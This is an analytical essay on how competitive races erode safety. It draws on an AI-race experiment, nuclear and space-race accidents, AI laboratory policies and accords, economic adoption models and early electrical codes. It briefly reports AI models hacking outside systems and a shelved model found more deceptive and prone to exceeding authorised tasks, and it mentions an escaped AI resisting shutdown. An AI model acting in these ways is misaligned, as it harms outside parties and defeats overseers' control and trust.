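Formal models assume that competitors calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in an online experiment. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other player, and in every round each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved the company forward one and a half steps instead of one and earned a larger immediate payment. The game ran for at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of stopping after each further one.

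The company that had gone further received a prize of 100 points, and tied companies shared it. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The probability of a setback rose with the proportion of the winner's choices that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found practically no difference (a standardised difference of −0.03, where 0.2 counts as small). Players' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, did not predict unsafe play either. A third group, with a maximum risk of 10%, played unsafely somewhat more often, by about a third of a standard deviation.

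The rules may explain why a maximum risk of 90% deterred so few people. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, a player who makes one unsafe choice against an opponent who makes none takes the whole prize and runs only a 10% risk of losing it. The 90% risk applies only to a player who is unsafe in every round.

The opponent's previous choice did predict unsafe play. In the simpler analyses, a player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.3 times the odds of choosing it in the next round. When the researchers allowed the effect to vary with the state of the race, the figure was closer to 1.8 for a player who had just played safely.

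The result in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe next by about a third. The effect was barely significant ($p = 0.048$) in one analysis and not significant ($p = 0.11$) in another that left out each player's first choice. For players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers describe these analyses as exploratory, and the variables together explain very little of the variation in players' choices.

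The experiment supports the idea that people become careless when their rivals are careless. However, every pair raced, so there is no group of unhurried players to compare them with. A setback also hurt only the company that suffered it, so the experiment doesn't show how people would treat a danger that falls on others.

### Nuclear and space races

Nuclear weapons and spaceflight were capability races with very few competitors, and their records are open enough to show which precautions people dropped.

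The physicist Harry Daghlian returned to his laboratory at Los Alamos on the night of 21 August 1945 to test how close a plutonium core was to a self-sustaining chain reaction. The rules called for a colleague to be present, but only a security guard was there. Daghlian dropped a brick of tungsten carbide, which reflects neutrons, onto the core and died 25 days later. After a review, Los Alamos required at least two people and audible alarms for such experiments. The following May, another physicist, Louis Slotin, was showing colleagues a similar procedure with the same core, holding up one half of a beryllium shell with a screwdriver instead of using spacers. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Los Alamos then stopped assembling cores by hand and moved its operators to a control room about a quarter of a mile away.

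Daghlian and Slotin were both still following wartime habits after the race had ended, when no wartime deadline required it. Japan had already announced its surrender when Daghlian had his accident, and although the army wanted the core for bomb tests in July 1946, Slotin's demonstration could have waited. Secrecy doesn't explain why these habits took so long to correct, because Slotin's group knew exactly what had happened to Daghlian.

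The Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak, in the Urals, worked to a deadline because Stalin wanted a bomb as soon as possible. Uranium was also scarce, so when the first reactor's fuel channels corroded early in 1949, managers had workers remove tens of thousands of radioactive uranium slugs, many by hand, for reuse in the reactor. The plant poured highly radioactive waste into the Techa river, which villagers downstream drank from. The Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949.

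On 29 September 1957 a waste tank at Mayak exploded. Its cooling had failed, and because of faulty instruments, the operators did not know how hot the waste had become. Managers who gave priority to plutonium had neglected waste storage for years, and no particular deadline explains the accident. The explosion contaminated some 20,000 square kilometres. The authorities eventually moved about 10,000 people, but they took a week or so to move the first group and did not tell them why. The Soviet government admitted the accident in 1989. Secrecy clearly delayed protection for the villagers, who did not know about the danger and so could not avoid it.

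On 24 October 1960, engineers at the Baikonur launch site were preparing the first flight of the R-16, a new intercontinental missile. Their commander, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, wanted to launch before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November. When faults appeared, the sensible step was to drain the corrosive fuel and clear the pad, which would have delayed the launch by weeks. Nedelin instead had the missile repaired while it was still fuelled, with scores of people around it. An electrical fault started the second-stage engine, and the fire killed Nedelin and, by most estimates, between 70 and 130 others. The government told the public that he had died in an air crash. Within the programme, an official commission investigated at once and the R-16 flew the following February, so the lie did little to delay the engineers.

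The American and Soviet space programmes both had fatal accidents in 1967. On 27 January three American astronauts died in a fire while rehearsing for Apollo 1, a flight NASA planned for February as a step towards landing on the Moon before 1970. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at more than atmospheric pressure, which makes ordinary materials burn fiercely, and the hatch took at least 90 seconds to open. Officials did not class the test as hazardous because the rocket held no fuel. In April the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed. All three earlier uncrewed tests of the Soyuz had gone badly wrong, but the Soviet leadership wanted a success in time for the May Day holiday. No Soviet crew had flown for two years, while the Americans had flown ten crewed missions.

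Each programme then waited about a year and a half or more before flying a crew again. NASA published its findings within months, and Congress held hearings. Soviet engineers worked in private, but they too knew that their spacecraft had killed its pilot. Secrecy between the rivals may have done some harm. In 1961 a Soviet trainee, Valentin Bondarenko, had burned to death in an oxygen-rich chamber, and the Soviet Union did not reveal it until the 1980s. But American researchers had already had oxygen fires, so the news probably would not have changed NASA's mind.

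These cases only partly fit the prediction that racing teams skip precautions. Deadline pressure is clear in 1949 and 1960, plausible in 1967 and nearly absent at Los Alamos. The cases are famous because people died, so they can't show how often races go well. NASA had no rival to beat when it lost the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 after engineers had warned about the cold, so schedule pressure can lead to such accidents without a race.

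Engineers usually corrected the fault when an accident killed the racers' own people in front of their colleagues, though at Los Alamos it took a second death. Harm continued for far longer when it fell on outsiders and took years to appear, as it did along the Techa River.

### AI laboratories since 2025

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have safety policies that take competitors' behavior into account. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the protection a dangerous model needs before release. The revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and keep its protection above the rival's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework made its adoption of some protections depend on whether others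 in the industry adopted similar ones.

In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral promise to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors kept going.

Like the teams in Armstrong's model, a laboratory can reason that if it stops and the others continue, the world faces the same danger with a less careful company in front. But every laboratory can make this argument, and if all of them act on it, the least careful one strongly influences the rest. That is why the conditions in OpenAI's policy matter. If a company must announce when it lowers its protections, its critics and regulators have information they can act on.

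Changes in how a company tests its models are stronger evidence of weakening safety than changes in its written policies. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months, and the newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, which may be partly true. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) cites the closing of safety teams at major laboratories as a sign that they are minimising the "alignment tax", the time and computing power that safety work takes. This evidence is also ambiguous, because a company may disband a team and move its members to other departments. More seriously, Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) relays a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed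 internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

A simple race model does not predict OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the release of its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model had fallen short on safety. The company had planned to add it to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) cited *The Wall Street Journal* as reporting that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

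The cancellation hurt OpenAI commercially. When Google took the benchmark lead in October, OpenAI did not have the model it had planned to sell. The decision shows that a leading laboratory can keep to its safety standard in a close race.

This case is limited evidence. OpenAI had just been through a public scandal over its models' attacks on outside systems, so another failure would have driven away customers and invited lawsuits. In the terms of the race models, OpenAI would have borne part of the harm itself. Holding back a finished model also sets a company back less than halting research. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost only weeks and kept its place in the race. A laboratory that expected to lose a year might decide differently.

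### Agreements among a few companies

A capability race has few enough competitors that they can meet in one room. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI met with the chipmaker Nvidia and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only a start.

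The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan argues that it will not slow the race. Audits could still reduce the danger. In Gan's calculation, requiring every laboratory to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%. The laboratories undo part of the benefit by moving computing power from customers to research, which raises research's share from 50% to 75%.

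Amodei had called earlier that month for companies to slow frontier development so that safety work could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh record that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support, while critics objected that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies. That objection has some force, because a limit on how fast anyone may advance preserves the current ranking, and the firms proposing it are at the top.

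Customers made a similar complaint in court on 18 September, when subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less, and an agreement to delay better models resembles that. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow waiver to cover talks about safety, whereas Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Even if the suit fails, it could lead company lawyers to forbid such talks. Each laboratory would then have to guess what its rivals will do, and a wrong guess could push them into racing in the range where Fudenberg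 and Koh find that both racing and restraint can last.

A limit also needs a measure. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Perplexity is easy to compute and tends to fall as developers train larger models on more text.

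Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting it could also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. A company could then stay under the limit on text prediction while its models became much better at writing software or breaking into computers. The objection is sound and applies to any single measure. The proposal could still work if companies agreed on several measures, but each one added would give them more to argue about and check.

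In Gan's model, laboratories could also remove the pressure to race by all publishing their research findings immediately. None could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger that its own research added, so they would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Real companies would publish late or withhold their best work, and foreign rivals would read what they published. Releasing open-weight models falls well short of publishing all findings, because a developer can release a model without revealing how it was made.

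### The capability race and the four questions

The laboratories set most of the safety standard. In 2026 Trump signed an order that lets the federal government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but developers' participation is voluntary. Newsday reported that he had postponed a similar policy because he worried it could weaken America's technological edge. A binding rule would at least have clear targets, because so few companies are at or near the frontier. Foreign governments would have to bind their own developers, and the enmity that Rendall and colleagues describe is an obstacle to that.

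The winner of a capability race takes most of the gain, while everyone shares the worst losses. In Gan's model, each of three laboratories counts a third of the danger from its own speed, but that danger includes only the laboratories' own lost future profits. The model leaves out harm to people who own no part of the laboratories, so even its common rule would still allow a pace too fast for the public. Smaller failures can also harm outsiders, such as the companies whose systems OpenAI's models attacked.

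Those attacks became known within weeks or months, and OpenAI's testers caught the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before its release. But in the formal models, disaster comes only after somebody has built a very powerful system, so competitors learn little about it from smaller accidents along the way. Gan places three quarters of the danger in the last three months of an eighteen-month race, which leaves hardly any time to notice a mistake and change course.

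Whether a laboratory can reverse a step depends on when it stops. It can cancel an unreleased model, losing the money already spent, and it can withdraw a model that customers use through its servers. It cannot retrieve open weights or make rivals forget a method they have learned, and an AI that had escaped human control might prevent anyone from switching it off. OpenAI was able to drop GPT-6.1 Astra in September partly because no customers depended on it yet.

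## How a race to deploy first weakens safety

Rivals in a diffusion race already have the technology, or can buy it, so each has to decide when to start using it. Economists studied that decision for decades before anyone applied their research to AI, and the early studies did not consider safety.

### When to buy the new machine

Reinganum (1981), in *On the diffusion of new technology*, models two identical firms that learn of a cost-cutting invention at the same time. The first to adopt it takes business from the other, but installation gets cheaper the longer a firm waits. In her model, the firms adopt at different dates because adopting first brings a bigger gain than adopting second. The high cost of installing early can therefore be worth paying for one firm but not for both.

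In an invented example, two insurers each earn 5 million a year. If only one automates its claims, it earns 10 million and its rival earns 4 million. Once both automate, each earns 6 million. The software costs 100 million today, its price falls by about 14% a year, and the interest rate is 5%. If each insurer must commit in advance to a date, one automates after about nine years and pays 25 million, and the other automates after about fifteen years and pays 10 million. After the cost of the software, the leader's profits are worth about 110 million in today's money and the follower's about 101 million. If neither automated, each insurer's profits would be worth 100 million.

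Reinganum's firms have to keep to the dates they chose, but *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) lets firms change their plans. If one insurer plans to automate in year nine, the other does better by going slightly earlier, and then the first does better by going earlier still. This continues until leading is worth no more than following. With the numbers above, the first insurer automates after three and a half years, when the software still costs 59 million. Both insurers end up with about 97 million, so trying to avoid going second has cost them the whole gain and a little more.

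Fudenberg and Tirole show, however, that if going first brings only a small gain, both firms can adopt late, which is better for both. The equal division of profits also does not generally hold for groups larger than two firms.

These models do not include accidents, but they do show how much sooner firms deploy when they race. An insurer that automates almost six years sooner gives up time in which the software would have become cheaper and other people might have found its faults.

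*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) surveys mixed evidence on how often firms race to adopt technology before their rivals. American steelmakers were slow to adopt the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance that dates from 1949. The first large producer adopted it in 1964, and by 1980 it accounted for 80% of capacity. A study of American newspapers in the 1960s found signs of pre-emption, because a paper whose only local rival had closed was less likely to install new presses. But a study of British machine tools found little evidence that the order of adoption mattered. Another study covered 50 markets and included failed pioneers, which earlier research had tended to leave out. It found that almost half the pioneers had failed and that later entrants did better on average. Managers may therefore overrate the value of being first, but a mistaken belief can still make them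 hurry.

### Deploy now or test first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, add danger to the choice of date. Two firms each have an AI product, and there are two periods. A firm can deploy its product at once, or spend the first period testing it and then decide. The model has six main quantities:

- $\lambda$ is the chance that a product is unsafe. An unsafe product always causes a disaster in the period when the firm deploys it.
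- $L$ is the firm's liability, meaning what a disaster costs the firm itself. The unit is the profit that a safe product earns in one period for a firm with no competitor.
- $\delta$ is the weight of the second period compared with the first.
- $\rho$ is the correlation between the two products' safety, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (both safe or both unsafe).
- $k$ is the share of the second-period market that a firm keeps if it deployed first and its rival followed. It is more than one half.
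- $\beta$ is the chance that a test catches an unsafe product. A test never condemns a safe one.

After the first period everyone can see whether a deployed product is safe, and a firm withdraws an unsafe one before it does more damage. If a firm with no competitor deploys an untested product for one period, it can expect to earn

$$E_s = (1-\lambda) - \lambda L$$

With a 20% chance of danger and a liability of 5, the firm's average payoff from deploying early is $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$, so it needs some other reason to do so.

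A firm may deploy before testing even if it has no rivals, because deploying a product is also a way to learn about it. If both periods count equally ($\delta = 1$), such a firm expects $2 \times 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$ from deploying at once, since it keeps a safe product on sale and drops an unsafe one. If it tests first, it expects $\beta - 0.2$, so it tests first only if the test catches more than 80% of faults. A company may skip a weak test because it thinks customers will find the faults faster, so a skipped test alone doesn't prove that the company was racing.

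To isolate competition, suppose that the test is perfect ($\beta = 1$). Deployment then teaches a firm nothing that the test would not, and if one owner controlled both firms, both would wait. Separate firms also think about market share. If both products turn out to be safe, a firm that deployed first on its own keeps more than half of the market. Economists call this a first-mover advantage, and Choi and colleagues attribute it partly to the data that early users supply and partly to the trouble of switching to another product. Its expected value is the preemption gain:

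$$E_p = \delta(1-\lambda)(1-\lambda+\rho\lambda)\left(k-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Multiplying the two factors in $\lambda$ gives the chance that both products are safe, which is 72% when $\rho = 0.5$. The table shows one firm's resulting payoffs, depending on what its rival does.

| First mover's share ($k$) | Preemption gain ($E_p$) | Rival waits: deploy or wait | Rival deploys: deploy or wait | Outcome |
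|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.216 | 0.456 or 0.440 | 0.340 or 0.224 | Both deploy untested |
| 70% | 0.144 | 0.384 or 0.440 | 0.340 or 0.296 | Both deploy or both wait |
| 60% | 0.072 | 0.312 or 0.440 | 0.340 or 0.368 | Both wait |

When the first mover keeps 80% of the market, each firm does better by deploying at once, whatever its rival does. In the resulting race to the bottom, both firms skip a test that would have caught every fault, and each takes on a 20% risk. Neither gets a head start, because they deploy at the same time. Each earns 0.34, whereas each would have earned 0.44 if both had waited. The 0.10 difference is each firm's half of the expected first-period loss.

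At 70%, a firm wants to deploy only if its rival does, so both wait or both deploy, depending on what each expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome, in which both deploy, a race driven by fear of missing out. A rumour that the other firm is about to launch is enough to start one, even without a large first-mover advantage. Fernández Domingos and Han's players behaved rather like this, taking more risks after their opponents had done so. A rule requiring both firms to test would leave neither firm worse off here, and a credible promise by each to wait could have the same effect.

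In general, whether the firms rush depends on how the preemption gain, $E_p$, compares with the expected loss, $|E_s|$. Both rush if $E_p$ is greater than $|E_s|$, and both wait if it is less than half of $|E_s|$. In between, either outcome can occur. The lower threshold is half the loss because two firms that deploy together split the market, and with it the liability. Splitting the liability is a reasonable assumption for harm to individual customers, such as wrongly refused insurance claims. It fits less well for a disaster that one product could cause alone, because the firm responsible would not pay only half just because it had a competitor.

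### How much the firms pay

The firm's liability may be much smaller than the damage to society. Choi and colleagues work out the liability that would make a firm with no competitor choose as society would. If $D$ is the total damage and customers gain $C$ for every 1 of profit, it is

$$L = \frac{D}{1+C}$$

For example, if a disaster costs society 20 and customers gain 3, the correct liability for a single firm is 5. The firm should pay less than the full damage because it receives less than the full benefit. But in the table, both firms rush at $k = 0.8$ with a liability of 5, so a liability that is right for one firm can be too low for two rivals.

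In the same example, if liability is below 4, the expected one-period payoff is positive, and even a single owner of both firms would deploy without testing. If liability is above about 6.2, both rivals wait. Competition can cause the rush only when liability is between 4 and about 6.2, so the race matters most for firms that are close to indifferent. When a product's failure costs its maker little, the main problem is the low liability.

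Real tests miss things, so a very high liability would discourage unsafe releases but also keep useful products off the market. That drawback doesn't appear in this example because a firm with a perfect test never has to pay. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, which limits what liability can do about a disaster. Choi and colleagues think direct regulation based on risk may be necessary, partly because policymakers have few ways to reduce a first-mover advantage.

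### Products with the same flaws

Rival systems tend to share flaws when firms build them in the same way or on the same models. This correlated risk makes a rush more likely. With a first-mover share of 76% and the other numbers unchanged, the preemption gain at $\rho = 0.5$ is 0.187, just below the expected loss of 0.2, so the firms might still both wait. If the two products are alike in every respect that affects safety ($\rho = 1$), the gain rises to 0.208 and both firms rush.

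A head start is useful only against a rival that survives. If the products are unrelated, a firm with a safe product has a 20% chance that its rival will fail and leave the market, in which case it would not have needed the head start. If the products are alike, a safe product always faces a safe competitor, so signing up customers first matters more.

Correlation also changes how a rush harms the public. The chance that both products are unsafe rises from 4% when they are unrelated to 20% when they are identical, while the chance that at least one is unsafe falls from 36% to 20%. Accidents are rarer, but each one affects the whole market and leaves customers with no safe product to switch to. Average damage is the same in both cases, but Choi and colleagues' damage figure leaves out the extra harm of losing every supplier at once. A hospital system in that position is probably in much more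 trouble than one that has lost half of its suppliers.

Two proposals are public support for open-weight models, to make it easier to compete with whoever deployed first, and wider access to computing power and data, so that researchers try different approaches. The two aims could conflict. If hundreds of companies build on the same free model, the first mover has less of an advantage, but those companies all inherit the model's faults.

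### Waiting for a rival to go first

When tests are imperfect, a rival's deployment is useful evidence. With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.5$, a firm that sees its rival's product prove safe can lower its estimate of its own product's risk from 20% to 10%. If the rival's product fails, the estimate rises to 60%. To bring it back to 20%, the firm would then need a clean result from a test that catches more than 83% of faults.

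A firm can therefore avoid a risk by letting another firm take it, which leads firms to wait too long instead of rushing. Suppose the products are identical in safety, the test catches 85% of faults and the first mover keeps only 55% of the market. A firm earns 0.30 if both deploy at once, 0.36 if it waits while its rival deploys, 0.26 if both wait and 0.24 if it deploys alone. Each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does, so both wait, although each would have earned more if both had deployed.

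Only the firms are sure to lose from this delay. In the same example, which weights both periods equally, early deployment harms society as a whole if the loss from a disaster is more than about 5.5 times the value of a safe product per period to firms and customers combined. Above that level, the firms' reluctance to deploy first protects everyone else.

Choi and colleagues also study intermediate values of correlation and test quality, with a liability of 1, meaning a disaster costs the firm exactly what a safe product would earn. If the first mover keeps 90% of the market, a rush can occur at moderate risk, between 50% and about 64%. Between 64% and 73%, firms may wait too long for their own good, and above 73% nobody deploys in the first period. If the first mover keeps 60%, a rush can occur only between 50% and 55%. Each problem can occur in its range for some combination of test quality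 and correlation, but the ranges don't predict how common it is.

An earlier model by Hoppe gives a similar result for technologies that may turn out to be useless. If success is likely, two firms race to adopt. Below a certain probability of success, each prefers to wait for the other's results, and the second adopter does better. Because racing wastes so much money, a small drop in the chance of success can turn the race into a waiting game and leave both firms better off.

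A capability race with a single prize has no such brake. In the example above, if the first mover's share rises from 55% to 100%, a firm that waits while its rival deploys earns nothing instead of 0.36, because no customers are left by the time it learns that its own product would have been safe. In Armstrong's model, no one can learn from a failure either, because a single disaster ends the game for everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* considers an extreme case in which the country that comes second in deploying artificial general intelligence has no chance of controlling it, so even a slim chance of controlling it by going first looks better than waiting. Sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to go first.

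Actual laboratories are somewhere in between. In Gan's main case, the winner gets only half of the industry's final value, and today several companies sell competing models at the same time. A laboratory can also learn from a rival's accident if the accident is small enough to survive. But that lesson becomes less useful as a race comes closer to having a single winner.

### How fast a whole economy should adopt

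Firms adopt a technology too fast or too slowly only relative to some better speed. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, calculate such a speed for an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, and if it does, some of the sectors that switched cannot go back.

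Their planner can learn whether the technology is harmful only by waiting. In their example there is a 20% chance that it is, and if so, the harm takes 20 years on average to appear. By their formula, the estimated risk falls to about 8% after 20 years without harm and 3% after 40. The planner therefore lets the least dangerous sectors switch first, so that few are stuck with the technology if it turns out to be harmful.

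The other figures in the example are a 4% discount rate, damage of one to five times a sector's output, and a 50% chance that a sector cannot return to the old technology. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the economy should take about 40 years to switch completely. If the new one improves by 3.8%, the switch should take almost 60 years. A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly because the damage it could do grows with its abilities. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses little of them.

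This result holds only if the damage is larger than what the sector produces with the new technology. If the damage is smaller, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. The example also starts with the two technologies equally good, so a sector gives up almost nothing at first by waiting. By the same formula, even the least dangerous sector should wait about 18 years in the slower case. An insurer whose software already halves the cost of a claim gives up much more by waiting, so the 40-year figure is not a useful estimate of how long it should wait.

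Private firms adopt AI faster than the planner would because they count only the damage they will have to pay for. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be ruinous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, so the sector that should adopt AI last may do so first. A single tax on AI use slows every sector but can't change the order. Barring the most dangerous sectors from using AI until the risk has fallen can change it, and Acemoglu and Lensman see a similar idea in the European Union's special rules for high-risk uses.

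In this model, one firm represents each sector, so it has no rivals. It still adopts too fast because it doesn't pay for all the harm, so adoption can be fast and careless without a race. Competition for market share would make the problem worse.

The planner's caution also depends on the assumption that people can learn about harms without using the technology. Joshua Gans (2024) questions that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Some harms appear only when the technology is used, so wider adoption reveals them sooner.

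In Gans's two-period set-up, the best speed of adoption depends on whether adoption can be undone. In an example with invented numbers, adopting a technology everywhere brings a benefit of 1 per period, there is a 22% chance that it also does damage of 5, and both periods count equally. Full adoption loses 0.1 on average in the first period, but society learns whether the technology is harmful. If society can switch it off again, it keeps the technology only if it is harmless. The average total over both periods is then 0.68, so fast adoption is the better choice. If adoption can't be undone, full adoption loses an average of 0.1 in both periods. The best choice is then to adopt in about 44% of cases, which may reveal the harm while keeping it out of more than half of the economy. If a laboratory could find the harm without any adoption, society should wait for the results.

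Gans thinks that laboratories are good at finding direct effects, such as those of a medicine, but much worse at finding effects that depend on how people respond. A short trial of a new social media algorithm may miss the harm it does by changing millions of people's habits over several years. He also recommends funding research on alternatives to the dominant AI design, so that there is something to switch to if it proves harmful. He cites nuclear power, where the industry adopted reactor designs that suited military needs over safer and more efficient ones.

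Neither argument justifies the speed that a race produces. Gans's planner adopts quickly to learn and stops if the results are bad, whereas rival firms adopt quickly to win customers and may have good reason to hide bad results. Where adoption is hard to reverse, the planner wants some places to adopt first while others wait. A race pushes everyone to adopt at once, which leaves few places unaffected if the harm turns out to be real.

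### What the model leaves out

The two firms Choi and colleagues consider build, test and sell their own products, whereas a diffusion race has many adopters, few of which built what they use. An insurer can test how a rented model handles its claims, but it can't inspect how the supplier trained the model. The supplier can test the model but doesn't know every way customers will use it. Each could reasonably assume that the other has done the important checks, so both could miss a fault.

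Adopters may also bear less of the damage. If the insurer's liability were 1 instead of 5, deploying untested for one period would bring an average profit of 0.6, even without competitors. A rule about who pays for the damage could then matter more than anything that slowed the race. But adopters that rent the same model share its flaws, so the first few to use it could provide evidence for hundreds of others. The rest then have a strong reason to wait, but only if they hear about the failures. Choi and colleagues assume that everyone hears about them after one period.

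They also let each firm choose only when to deploy, though they acknowledge that real firms choose how much to spend on safety as well. An adopter can deploy first with a small trial, or with a clerk checking every decision, and competition might reduce that checking without changing the launch date.

Slow harm weakens both forces that hold firms back in the model. If an automated claims system overcharges one group of customers and nobody notices for ten years, its clean record after one year is poor evidence that it is safe. A cautious rival that spends that year watching loses market share and learns very little. Delay also reduces the present value of the liability. At an interest rate of 10%, a payment of 5 due in ten years is worth about 1.9 today. Using 1.9 instead of 5 changes the one-period payoff from a loss of 0.2 to a profit of about 0.4, so the firm deploys without a test.

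A firm that can't withdraw a system once it is deployed has more reason to be careful, provided that it has to pay for the damage. Suppose that the two firms in the table had to keep their products on the market for both periods and pay for the damage each time. Deploying untested would then lose each of them 0.2 in total, whereas a firm that tested first could never lose money. Both would wait, even where the first mover keeps 80% of the market. If the damage falls on other people, the firm has no such reason for care, and those people have to live with the system. For this reason, the tax that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend is higher where a sector is less likely to be able to reverse its adoption of the technology, and where more of the damage falls on outsiders.

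Their example of a step that may be impossible to undo is the use of language models in secondary schools. A school that allows them early may please parents and pupils immediately. If the models harm learning, the pupils will suffer most, and it could be years before anyone is sure. By then teachers may have rebuilt their courses around the models, and a school that wanted to stop using them would have to do so while neighbouring schools continued.

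## Electrification: safety rules written while the technology spread

Americans began buying electric light around 1880, before anyone in the country had written safety rules for it. Over the next fifty years electricity reached most factories and homes, and the rules expanded as it spread. Most buyers used electricity rather than developing the technology, so the history shows what can happen to safety standards during diffusion.

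### Forty years from the lamp to the factory

Thomas Edison demonstrated his light bulb in 1879 and opened a power station in Pearl Street, New York, in 1882. The table shows how slowly customers adopted electricity. The 1899 figures come from a summary of Paul David's *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), the later factory figures from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999), and the later household figures from census statistics.

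| Year | Homes with electricity | Electricity's share of factory power |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 3% | under 5% |
| 1919–20 | 35% | just over 50% |
| 1929–30 | 68% | nearly 80% |

David and Wright blame the factory delay partly on the old equipment. An owner whose steam engine still worked gained little by scrapping it, so many added a few electric motors, each turning a shaft that drove a group of machines. Adoption also depended on the price of electricity, which became much cheaper in real terms after about 1914, when large regional power companies displaced small local plants. In the 1920s many firms built new factories designed for electricity, and manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5% a year after three decades of growth below 1%.

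*Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, found that factories that adopted electricity raised their output and productivity relative to those that did not. Competition therefore gave owners a reason to hurry, but a weak one, because many could wait until they needed a new building. Electrification is therefore a milder test of racing pressure than a technology that competitors can rent and start using within a month.

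### Fire insurers write the first rules

On 6 May 1881 Edison assured New York's fire insurers by letter that his system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire". The textbook *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician* contrasts that letter with at least 23 electrical fires in New England by the end of the year. According to *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021), one company reported these fires in 23 of the 65 mills it insured there.

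The New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers, adopted a one-page standard on 19 October 1881. Wires had to conduct 50% more than the lamps required, carry two coats of insulation and stay a set distance apart. Arc lamps, which made light by passing a current between two carbon rods, needed glass globes to catch the sparks. Anyone who wanted to use electric light had to apply with a three-foot sample of the wire and an electrician's certificate stating how much current it could carry. The national association of fire insurers adopted the rules in 1882. By May 1883 Edison was writing to the New York insurers for a copy of the form they used to approve installations.

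Insurers acted so quickly because they paid for the fires. A mill owner might gamble on cheap wiring, and a contractor had usually left long before anything burned, but an insurer covering hundreds of mills could expect to lose money on bad wiring every year. It could inspect a building and refuse to cover it, but if it acted alone, an owner who disliked its demands could have switched to a less strict company. By setting rules together, the insurers made switching much less attractive. They faced the same problem as the two firms in Choi and colleagues' model, each of which would test its product if it could be sure that the other would too.

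### Five codes and one conference

Other groups then wrote their own rules, and by 1895 five conflicting electrical codes were in use in the United States, so one inspector could reject a fitting that another had approved. On 18 and 19 March 1896 insurers, engineers, architects, telegraph companies and manufacturers met in New York to agree on a single code. The minutes of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules record what each group wanted.

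The electricity companies had a commercial reason to want one code. C. H. Wilmerding, president of their association, complained that they often had to throw out large stocks of material when the rules changed. The conference limited the manufacturers' influence by letting them attend and speak at later meetings but not vote on the rules.

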